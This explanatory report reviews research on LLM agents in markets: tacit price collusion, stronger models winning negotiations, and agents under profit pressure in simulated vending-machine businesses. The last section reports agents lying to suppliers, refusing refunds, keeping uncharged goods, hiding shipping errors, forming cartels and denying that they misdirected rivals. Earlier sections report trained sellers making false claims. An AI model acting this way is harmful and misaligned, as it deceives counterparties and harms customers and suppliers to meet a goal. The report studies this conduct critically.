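These results conflict less than they seem. When firms choose quantities, a firm that expands can't take all of a rival's customers by charging slightly less, so competition is weaker from the start. The five sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study also stayed somewhat above their competitive price.

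### Mixed sellers

Real competitors are unlikely to use identical agents, so Keppo and colleagues also paired different ones.

- **Patience.** One agent had instructions to consider only the current period's profit. The average price was 10% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for two patient agents.
- **Data.** One agent couldn't see its rival's past prices. It settled at about 1.60 in a typical run, and its better-informed rival undercut it at 1.55. On average prices were 7% above the competitive level.
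- **Size.** A 14-billion-parameter model played against the 32-billion one. Prices took more than twice as long to settle but ended 21% above the competitive level, almost as high as with identical models.
- **Type of algorithm.** The rival used Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error how much profit each price brings. Prices never settled. In the last period the cheaper of the two sellers was 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learning program had stopped learning, and 8% above it when the program was still learning.

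Mixing algorithms prevented a stable price, but customers facing the program that was still learning paid no less than customers facing the pair with unequal data. This casts doubt on Keppo and colleagues' claim that mixing algorithms disrupts collusion entirely, because prices can be volatile and still high.

### What the agents can see

The result for unequal data suggests that agents need to see each other's prices to keep prices high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues examined this more closely in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (October 2026). They started with a set-up like Fish and colleagues' and changed one feature at a time, running each version five times. They scored prices from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly).

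The original set-up scored close to 1. The score stayed high when the agent had to choose from a list of prices, or give probabilities for several prices instead of naming one. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the score, and so did replacing the full market history with a summary. When Bichler and colleagues combined these last two changes, asked for probabilities, and let the agent revise them only every 50 periods, the score fell to 0.13.

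The agents' notes also changed. When agents had the full history and could see the rival's prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the rival. When they had only a summary and couldn't see the rival's prices, that share was 3–6%, and they wrote mostly about which of their own prices had earned money. An agent that doesn't consider how its rival will react has little reason to pass up a profitable price cut.

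Bichler and colleagues also tested a more competitive market, in which the products are identical and every buyer goes to the cheapest seller. Competition should drive the price down almost to cost. Agents that saw everything still kept prices so high that consumers received 15% of the total surplus. When the agents saw summaries and prices were hidden from them, consumers received 95%.

Hiding prices didn't always keep them low when the two agents had different set-ups. In one run, an agent that could see everything faced an agent that could not see its rival's prices. The first agent kept returning to a high price, and the second learned from its own sales that it could charge a lot too. The average price was 0.26. The maximum was 0.36, and anything up to about 0.13 counted as competitive. This pairing was run only once, as were their markets with three and four sellers. Three fully informed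 agents averaged 0.26, and four held the maximum. This is the opposite of what Keppo and colleagues found for larger markets, but one run of each is too little evidence to set against ten.

### Does a high price prove collusion?

Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any supracompetitive outcome, such as high prices, that learning algorithms reach without a human designing them to. Economists usually define collusion more narrowly, as sellers keeping prices high because they expect rivals to punish a price cut, when they would otherwise undercut them. High prices can have other causes, so they aren't enough to show collusion in this narrower sense.

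The simplest explanation for high prices is that the agent is bad at setting them. An agent that misjudges demand might charge too much even without a rival. Fish and colleagues guarded against this by first testing models as monopolists and choosing the one that did best. Keppo and colleagues checked more directly by telling two DeepSeek agents to care only about the current period, which removes the incentive to keep a rival's goodwill. The agents charged 1.47, exactly the competitive price. The same model charged 1.80 when it also cared about future periods, so incompetence doesn't easily explain the higher price.

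GPT-5-mini did badly on the same check. Two impatient copies charged 1.05, barely above cost, although a seller that cares only about today's profit should charge 1.47. Two patient copies charged 2.31, far above the monopoly price of 1.92. At 2.31 each seller earns about 24 per period, hardly more than the 22.3 it would earn under full competition, while buyers pay over 50% more. These agents responded to the instruction to be patient, but so crudely that "collusion" overstates what they did.

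Programs can also reach high prices without taking rivals into account. Bichler and colleagues tested UCB, a standard learning algorithm that records how much each price has earned and favours prices whose earnings are still uncertain. Two copies, each learning only from its own profits, stayed near the maximum price even though buyers could choose the cheaper seller. Most of the other standard algorithms drifted down to competitive prices, though some took millions of periods.

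Following a rival's price doesn't prove that agents are keeping prices high either. When Garra repeated Fish and colleagues' estimates with DeepSeek-V3.1, agents followed their rival's last price about twice as closely under P2 as under P1, even though they competed harder under P2 and set prices below the competitive level.

Conversely, prices can stay high when a seller doesn't punish undercutting. In another of Bichler and colleagues' runs, one agent charged the maximum in each of the last 100 periods. Its rival matched that price in two-thirds of those periods and charged slightly less in the others, when it took every customer. The first agent never retaliated and earned about a third of the profit. Customers paid nearly the monopoly price throughout. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion," partly because it has a specific legal meaning.

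The better evidence of deliberate restraint comes from agents that pass up an easy gain. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had agents running two firms decide how much of two products to make over 50 rounds, without telling them when the game would end. Each firm could make one of the products for 40 a unit and the other for 50. In a run with GPT-4.1, each firm took over the product it could make more cheaply and left the other to its rival for the rest of the game.

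Under Lin and colleagues' demand formula, the only seller of a product maximizes its profit by making 60 units, which sell for 70 each and earn a profit of 1,800 a round. If the other firm returned to that product with 20 units, the price would fall to 60. The returning firm would gain 200 in that round and the incumbent would lose 600. Both firms passed up this gain round after round. Some specialization would be efficient anyway, because each firm made the product it was better at, but in equilibrium each would also have made some of the other product and the price would have been about 63. Consumers in this run received 73% of the surplus they would have had in that equilibrium.

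Lin and colleagues tested six models and found that many divided the markets, while only a few also restricted output at consumers' expense. Each model played only against a copy of itself, so the results don't show whether two different models would divide a market as neatly.

Deshpande and Jacobson make a similar argument for their quantity-setting agents. GPT-4 chose close to optimally against opponents that always played the equilibrium and against opponents that always gave the most profitable response to the last round, but it cut its output against other language model agents. Its investment decisions, which affected only its own costs, also stayed closer to the optimum than its production decisions, which affected everyone's price. A confused agent would be unlikely to make mistakes only where they raised prices.

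A more decisive test would force one seller to cut its price and check whether the others reacted strongly enough to wipe out its gain. Bichler and colleagues say that something like this would be needed to show that their agents had reached an equilibrium, and they don't claim to have shown it. Customers may not care whether the sellers are colluding or just bad at competing, since they pay the same price either way, but the difference matters for predicting when prices will fall. Prices should fall as models improve if the agents are just bad at competing, but not if they are deliberately holding back.

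### Would human sellers charge less?

People also collude in laboratory markets, at least small ones. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), the economists Huck, Normann and Oechssler had volunteers choose quantities in markets of two to five firms. Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three tended to produce the equilibrium amount. Groups of four or five didn't collude, producing about the equilibrium amount or more.

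Two GPT-4 or DeepSeek agents that keep prices high are therefore doing what pairs of people sometimes do. If agents differ from people, it is in larger markets. Keppo and colleagues' three agents charged the full monopoly price, and prices in their groups of four and five stayed 23% and 15% above the competitive price. Deshpande and Jacobson's larger markets were also uncompetitive, and they match the human experiments more closely because their firms also chose quantities. This suggests that language model agents can sustain high prices among more sellers than people can. The evidence is only suggestive because the human and AI experiments differ in demand, instructions, length and the information they gave the players.

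A fairer comparison with humans exists for older algorithms. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2024), Werner ran the same market with human volunteers, Q-learning programs and a mixture of both. In markets with two sellers, prices tended to rise with the number of programs. Repeating this experiment with language models would be fairly cheap and would answer much of the question.

People also seem to react more sensibly than GPT-4 to being made impatient. In a version of P2, Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that profit now is always better than profit later. It charged 1.685 on average, compared with 1.689 before, and its plans mentioned price wars more often. They contrast this with a 1993 laboratory experiment by Feinberg and Husted, in which discounting the future reduced collusion among people. But they didn't tell GPT-4 how much better early profit was. A seller can sustain high prices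 if it gives the next period at least about 39% of the weight of the current one, so a GPT-4 agent with a mild preference for early profit would have been right to carry on as before.

Experienced managers may price more like the models than student volunteers do. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Huffman and Liu, who asked managers how they would set prices and looked at the prices they charged. Managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high. Those with weaker skills overestimated how much they would gain by undercutting competitors, got into more price wars and earned less. A firm's prices might well rise if it replaced a weak manager with a language model, but might not change if the manager was strong.

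### Bringing prices down

A shopkeeper who wants to stay within the law can't learn much by asking a model whether it will collude. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 in ChatGPT, it replied that it would not, though the same family of model had just kept prices high in their experiments.

Garra tested three ways to lower prices, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and seven runs for each version. The first added a warning to the prompt that the market was being observed. The second subtracted expected damages from the profit shown to each agent. These damages grew with the amount a firm had overcharged so far and with the chance that a regulator would notice. The last added a third seller that chose its prices at random around 1.47. The table gives the average price the two agents charged.

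| Measure | P1 | P2 | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The warning removed more than half of the P1 overcharge, and the damages removed most of it, although the agents' notes gave no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Garra also reports that the gap between P1 and P2 was no longer statistically significant under any of the three measures. With only seven runs, the experiment could easily have been too small to detect the gap.

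The third seller had the largest effect, but the agents also had fewer customers to share. A government can encourage new firms to enter a market, but it can't easily supply one that sets its prices at random. Damages are more realistic, since courts already award them. But the regulator in the experiment knew the exact competitive price, and in a real market the two sides usually argue mainly about what that price is.

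A prompt against collusion can also lower prices too far. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid colluding, without explaining how, the price fell from 2.31 to 1.04. Customers would benefit, but each seller would earn about 2 per period instead of the 22 it could earn by competing normally. No firm would keep that instruction for long, and a regulator would find it hard to check whether a firm was using it.

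Limiting what agents can see looks more practical. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that withholding rivals' prices and detailed histories from both sellers' agents can remove most of the overcharge. But shops display their prices publicly, so a firm could give its agent the missing data at any time, and its profits would probably rise if its competitors did the same.

Deshpande and Jacobson propose regulating only the largest firms. In their markets, prices returned to the equilibrium level when the top few firms had to choose whatever output was most profitable given what the others had just produced. The remaining language model agents then competed too, without any new instructions. Most firms would be unregulated, but the regulator would need to know each large firm's costs and the demand for its products well enough to tell when it was holding back output.

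## Do stronger agents take advantage of weaker ones in negotiation?

People whose agents run on stronger models usually get better prices, at least when both agents' models come from the same developer. It's much less clear that stronger agents win by lying. Deals that leave one side worse off than no deal come mostly from weak models' own mistakes. None of the experiments with unequal models had people negotiate the same deals, so there is no direct comparison with humans.

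### Three meanings of exploitation

Suppose a seller would accept 40 for an item and a buyer would pay up to 60. The gap of 20 is the surplus, and the price determines how the two sides divide it. At a price of 50, each side gains 10. At 55, the seller gains 15 and the buyer gains 5. If they fail to agree, neither gains anything.

"Exploitation" could mean at least three things here. A skilled seller might persuade the buyer to pay 55 without saying anything false. This is just hard bargaining, and the buyer still gains from the deal, though less than at 50. The seller might instead reach 55 by lying, such as by inventing a rival buyer who has offered 54. Or the buyer's agent might agree to pay 65, which leaves its principal 5 worse off than walking away. Pressure, deceit or bad arithmetic could each cause an agent to accept such a deal.

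Hard bargaining is uncooperative in a narrow sense, because dropping the price from 55 to 50 would move 5 from the seller to the buyer. But the agent's principal would pay for that concession, as it would for a generous offer in the ultimatum game.

### Buying and selling with unequal agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents received the list price. The buyer also received its budget, and the seller received the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The researchers repeated each negotiation with five budgets, from 20% above the list price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

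OpenAI's o3 bargained best overall and GPT-3.5 worst. Zhu and colleagues paired three weak models with DeepSeek-R1, which they treated as strong, to estimate how much a weak agent costs its user. They compared 39 negotiations in which every pairing reached a deal.

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from list price | Average payment compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
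| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

A weak seller lost far more than a weak buyer. Zhu and colleagues describe the last three rows as lost profit, but the figures are for the price paid, and profit would fall by much more. If a product lists at $100 and costs the seller $70, increasing the discount from 6.1% to 17.4% lowers the price by 12% but cuts the profit by nearly half, from about $24 to about $13. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so property must dominate the percentages in the last column.

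These results are all examples of hard bargaining, and the study didn't measure lying. Buyers were prompted not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but keeping a budget private isn't lying about it.

Some agents also made losing deals despite instructions to reject them. Qwen2.5 7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. The rates were 6.3% and 5.8% for GPT-3.5, and 2.7% and 0.5% for o3. The test was deliberately harsh, because when the buyer's budget is below the seller's cost, any deal breaks at least one side's limit and the agents should walk away. The rates combine all opponents, so they don't show whether stronger agents pushed weaker ones into these deals.

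Overpayment looks more like one agent taking advantage of another. Some buyers paid more than the list price when their budget was 20% above it. Zhu and colleagues read a sample of the conversations and found that the seller had often asked for the budget early on. The buyer revealed it, and the seller then aimed for that figure, without needing to lie. If the buyer could have paid the list price elsewhere, it lost money on the deal even though it stayed within budget. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid.

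Buyer agents bargained less when they had more to spend, often accepting the first price within budget. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. A user could lose money just by giving an agent a generous budget, whichever model the seller uses.

Other negotiations ended in deadlock. The buyer, most often Qwen2.5 7B on a low budget, kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its lowest price, until the negotiation reached its 30-round limit. Neither side gains from a deadlock, so it isn't exploitation in any of the three senses.

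### A market for employees' belongings

The most realistic test is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. Each employee had a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, and the employees couldn't intervene.

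Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Anthropic honoured the deals from one of the all-Opus runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees learned which run was real and how the runs differed only after completing a survey.

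Opus got better prices than Haiku as both buyer and seller. The table shows Anthropic's estimates for the same items, with approximate 95% ranges derived from its p-values.

| Comparison | Price difference | p-value | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus sells instead of Haiku, 44 items from the mixed runs | $3.64 higher | 0.011 | $0.90 to $6.40 |
| Opus sells instead of Haiku, all four runs | $2.68 higher | 0.030 | $0.30 to $5.10 |
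| Opus buys instead of Haiku, all four runs | $2.45 lower | 0.015 | $0.50 to $4.40 |

The average item sold for about $20, so a gap of $2.50 is more than a tenth of the price. But the ranges are wide, so the true advantage could be very small. Some gaps were much larger. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bike when Opus sold it and $38 for the same bike when Haiku did. People represented by Opus also made about two more deals each.

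Employees didn't seem to notice the difference, even though they had seen their results from all four runs. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Employees may have found it hard to spot a difference of a few dollars per item when each run also produced a different set of purchases.

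Telling an agent to be aggressive made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. After adjusting for this, the gap was about $1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Anthropic also notes that its result somewhat conflicts with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompts affected how well their agents performed.

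Project Deal's price gaps are evidence of hard bargaining. At least one agent also lied about why it was slow to reply. While negotiating a day out with a colleague's dog, it said it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a human online, and the claim had no obvious effect on the deal.

### When the stronger model doesn't win

Stronger models also did better in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), as long as both models came from OpenAI. A buyer and a supplier negotiated the order size and the total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus in negotiations between GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini.

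| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2 got a larger share of the surplus than GPT-5-mini did against the same opponent, whether buying or selling. As in Zhu and colleagues' study, the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. A user buying from GPT-5.2 would have gained less than 3 points by upgrading from GPT-5-mini. Every mixed pair reached a deal, and the total surplus was about the same as when both sides used the same model.

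The pattern did not hold between developers when Liang and Xu paired the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with each other. The table shows the buyer's share in those negotiations, along with the results for each model against itself.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro buys** | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
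| **Qwen3-Max buys** | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Which model takes advantage of which depends a good deal on who is buying. Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller but the strongest buyer, getting more than the other two from every seller. Liang and Xu call Gemini 3 Pro the strongest in mixed pairings, partly because it took an average of 66.7% as a buyer. But that average includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, while Qwen3-Max's own average as a buyer in mixed pairings doesn't. Gemini still came out ahead of each rival when both roles are counted.

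The splits were also less lopsided than theory predicts. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly each side's profit would shrink with every extra round. When delay reduced the buyer's profit much faster than the seller's, the buyer's equilibrium share was only about 13% of the surplus, because the seller lost less by waiting. Buyers in that position got 46.1% when the two agents came from different developers.

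Losing deals were common only among the least capable models. The two weakest, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 14B, made them in 36.2% and 20.0% of negotiations, although the prompt told both sides to reject any contract with a negative expected profit. In about four-fifths of all the losing deals that Liang and Xu analysed, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from reselling the goods. The two weakest models were negotiating with copies of themselves, so their losing deals weren't caused by a stronger opponent. A stronger opponent could presumably profit from the same mistakes, but Liang and Xu didn't test the weakest models against stronger ones. The flagship models made three losing deals in 1,440 negotiations with each other, and Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three.

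*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) used the bargain described above, with limits of 40 and 60. Six models played 120 games each as buyer and as seller. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one that tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, even though Ríos and colleagues say its scores on general benchmarks are close to GPT-4.1's.

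Capability and bargaining performance are even less closely linked in older models. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) scored buyers on both the price they paid and whether they got the product they wanted. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.257 and GPT-4o scored 1.247, although Zhu and colleagues had found GPT-3.5 to be the weakest of nine negotiators.

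### Do stronger models concede less and open harder?

Within a model family, stronger models seem to concede less. When selling to GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 held out for an average of 2.46 rounds and earned $931 per deal, compared with 2.03 rounds and $680 when the roles were reversed. Making GPT-5.2 reason for longer didn't change how it split the surplus, so the advantage doesn't come simply from more thinking.

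A seller can also gain by anchoring, or opening with an extreme price to pull the final price towards it. Liang and Xu found that Gemini 3 Pro often claimed 82–92% of the surplus in its first offer. GPT-5.2, also a flagship, reasoned more about fair splits and covering its costs. In Project Deal, Opus opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several agents bid, while Haiku opened at $40 and sold it for $35. These examples suggest that anchoring depends more on the particular model than on its overall capability.

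Ríos and colleagues argue that capable models remain highly vulnerable to anchoring. When models played copies of themselves, opening and final prices correlated at 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because both prices are measured relative to the same two limits, which changed from game to game. Even if every seller opened at 60 and every deal closed at 50, the two relative prices would rise and fall together as the limits changed.

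Oh and colleagues have better evidence because they changed the opening price themselves. When they lowered the seller's first price for a camera from $550 to $520, three Gemini models paid between $5 and $15 less on average. Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $12.50 less and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash about $5 less, so the more capable model was no less influenced by the opening price.

Stronger agents may get better deals from weaker ones without setting out to exploit their weakness. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) finds that models can mostly work out what the other side wants but don't use this to plan a series of offers. Opening prices and a habit of accommodating the latest request influence the outcome more.

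### Training an agent to make a profit

Training a model specifically to bargain can matter more than its general capability. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as a seller using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task repeatedly and training strengthens the behaviour that earns the most reward. The seller negotiated separately with three buyers and could sell to only one. Its reward was the share it kept of the gap between its cost and the list price, with a penalty for selling below cost.

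The trained seller kept 70% of the possible profit in the deals it made, up from 5% before training. GPT-5.1, set to reason at length, kept only 18%, so it took little advantage of its customers. Much of the trained seller's improvement came from choosing the right customer. It sold to the buyer with the largest budget in 99.5% of its deals, compared with 38.2% for GPT-5.1.

In a second test, with five buyers and less predictable budgets, the trained seller kept 77% of the gap but made a deal in only 71% of negotiations. GPT-5.1 kept 42% and made a deal in 95%. The trained seller still earned more overall.

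Training a buyer has a similar effect. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer that learned to open with aggressive offers and take a large share of the surplus while still closing most deals.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports a trade-off between gaining a larger share of the surplus and completing deals. Training a model to imitate example negotiations roughly doubled its share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but lost some of the extra surplus. However, buyers that gave in quickly had both the lowest share of the surplus and the fewest completed deals.

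### Do stronger agents lie more?

Liu and colleagues' trained seller learned to say things that weren't true. When selling a pushchair accessory that cost it $18.75 and was listed at $34.99, it told one buyer "I cannot go below $34.99" and later sold to another for $32.50. The paper describes this as anchoring. It is also a false statement about what the seller could accept, though human sellers often make similar claims. The second buyer's limit was $38.37, so they still gained almost $6. The reward penalized sales below cost but not false statements, so training gave the model no reason to avoid them.

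*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training an agent to maximize its own gains made it a stronger negotiator but a less honest one. Agents that knew something their counterpart didn't were systematically dishonest even before this training, but they gained nothing by it, perhaps because the other side only partly believed them. When both sides had this training, the results favoured sellers, and the two sides together gained less than untrained agents did.

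General capability has a weaker connection with lying. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models, most often o4-mini, invented outside offers to strengthen their position. The lying was specific to particular models, and the comparison doesn't show that it increases with capability.

Liang and Xu studied negotiations in which a buyer expecting high demand could get a better price by pretending that demand was low. Buyers in that position did this in about 14% of their turns, based on a language model's classification of their reasoning. Some agents also appealed to fairness in their messages while reasoning privately about their own profit. How often this happened varied by the model's developer and the agent's role, and stronger models did not clearly do it more.

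### How people bargain

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) provides the closest human comparison. It had people, language models and a mathematical bargaining program play the same game. The program tried to get as much as it could and often refused offers. People made strategic concessions motivated by fairness. The language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. All three could still end up with similar totals. Because the models accepted most offers, this study gives no sign that they are harsher than people.

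A 2026 study by Kirshner and colleagues, summarized by Liang and Xu, found that models were more inclined than people to reach an agreement. This reduced waste but may have made the results more unequal, because an agent keen to agree will sometimes accept a poor share. Inequality can therefore come from weaker agents giving in too easily as well as from stronger ones pressing too hard.

*LLM Rationalis?* reports that about 30% of the strategies people used involved active listening and asking about the other side's needs, compared with less than 5% for every model. Such questions can reveal a deal that suits both sides better, so models may miss some of these deals even when they are willing to compromise on price.

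Liang and Xu describe another 2026 study, by Chen and Huang, in which people acting as retailers bargained with language models acting as their suppliers. The models reproduced many of the patterns seen when people bargain with each other, but behaved consistently only after the researchers told them the minimum profit to accept. The study provides evidence about models in general, but it doesn't show how a skilled person treats an unskilled one.

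The experiments with unequal agents therefore show unequal outcomes, but they don't show that agents cooperate less than humans. Skilled human negotiators presumably get better prices from novices too, which is one reason firms hire them. Anthropic could have compared the agents with humans by having its employees haggle over the same belongings themselves. The employees' instructions to Claude suggest that the results would have varied. One employee wanted to seem nice to coworkers and "not a haggler", while another told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first".

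## How do agents treat others when they are pressed to reach a goal?

When told to earn as much as possible, many agents lie to suppliers, refuse refunds or fix prices with rivals. Others deal honestly under the same instructions. One of these, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has earned more than any other model in the main test, so an agent doesn't have to cheat to do well.

Goal pressure is a strong instruction or incentive to reach a target, with little guidance on which means are allowed. Most of the evidence comes from simulated vending machine businesses. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had agents run one for a year with the goal of maximizing profit. They neither told the agents to cut legal or ethical corners nor forbade it. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), they found a "broad pattern" of misconduct, including withholding refunds from customers and colluding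 on prices. Soltes says the agents did this deliberately to make more money.

The vending machine tests described below don't measure human honesty, so they can't show whether agents cheat more often than people would.

### A year with a vending machine

The start-up Andon Labs built the first version of its vending machine test to see whether agents could stay coherent over a long task. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot its orders or got stuck in a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. The paper's human baseline, a final net worth of about $844, measures earnings rather than conduct.

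The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an agent $500 and one simulated year. The agent looks for wholesalers online, orders stock by email, fills the vending machine and sets prices. Sales depend on factors including price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

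Some of the simulated suppliers try to cheat the agent, for instance by advertising one deal and delivering another. Honest suppliers also push for high prices, deliveries arrive late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. Unhappy customers write to demand refunds.

According to the prompt, only the agent's year-end bank balance counts. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a further instruction to do "whatever it takes" to maximize the balance. An agent could read that as permission to cheat, but that can't fully explain the cheating, because some models pursued the same goal without lying.

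In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade stock and send money, but each has its own score. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the agents know their rivals are AI systems but see only human names, so they can't tell which model they are dealing with. An agent can also report a rival to management. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that every report gets the same automated reply and leads to nothing further.

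### Lies to suppliers

Models often misremember prices, so a false statement isn't always a lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. All three models lied by this definition.

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid a distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these lower figures were the distributor's prices. It also claimed to have bought from the distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks.

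In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, but the supplier refused. Opus told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. If Opus bought from the competitor, the lie cut the cost of each soda by about a quarter.

xAI's Grok 4.7 used the same trick on a smaller scale. It asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 whether it could match $2.45. Two steps later it told another supplier that the wholesaler's price was $2.45. GPT-6 Sol also invented a quote from its current supplier, the first time that Andon Labs had seen one of OpenAI's GPT models lie to a supplier.

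Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had told more elaborate stories. According to the website Claude World, the model won a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. But it had also bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. It also cited prices for chips that appear nowhere in the simulation's records.

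A supplier deceived this way may still have profited, but it gave up part of the surplus because of a claim it could not easily check. Because some suppliers are dishonest, agents have good reason to be suspicious, but not to lie to suppliers that have done nothing wrong.

Some agents also took advantage of suppliers' mistakes. GPT-6 Sol kept goods the supplier had never charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments as a general policy. That seems worse than a single lapse, because the agent consults its notes all year and will probably treat the next mistake the same way.

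### Refusing refunds

Withholding refunds is even simpler, since the agent can save money just by ignoring an email. In one of Andon's comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 paid all of them and Opus 4.7 paid none.

Claude Opus 5 was almost as strict in July 2026. TechRepublic reports that it paid customers a total of $8.54 over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens and had no clear penalty. Of the models Andon Labs tested in September, Opus 5.5 still refused refunds and Grok 4.7 refused most of them.

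Opus 5 may have been right about the penalty, because the sales factors that Andon lists don't include the shop's reputation. Refusing a refund may therefore not have reduced the agent's later sales. A real shop would have to worry about bad reviews, disputed card payments and consumer law. An agent that refuses refunds only because refusing carries no penalty might pay them in a real shop, but the simulation can't show whether it would.

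### Cartels and broken truces

The pricing agents described earlier kept prices high without communicating. In the Arena, agents can propose a price agreement by email, and several have done so.

Opus 4.6 organized a cartel with its three rivals, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The newsletter of the business magazine Inc. quotes Opus 4.6's invitation to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. In such an agreement the sellers cooperate with each other, but their customers pay higher prices.

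Opus 4.6 was less cooperative in other dealings with the same rivals. It kept its cheap suppliers secret and sent competitors to expensive ones. Several simulated months later it denied doing this, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock. Misdirecting competitors to expensive suppliers was deceitful, while the markup was just hard bargaining, since a rival could refuse to buy.

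In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did, although Andon had previously seen it take part in cartels. Fable 5 also planned to make one competitor a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate that competitor's prices.

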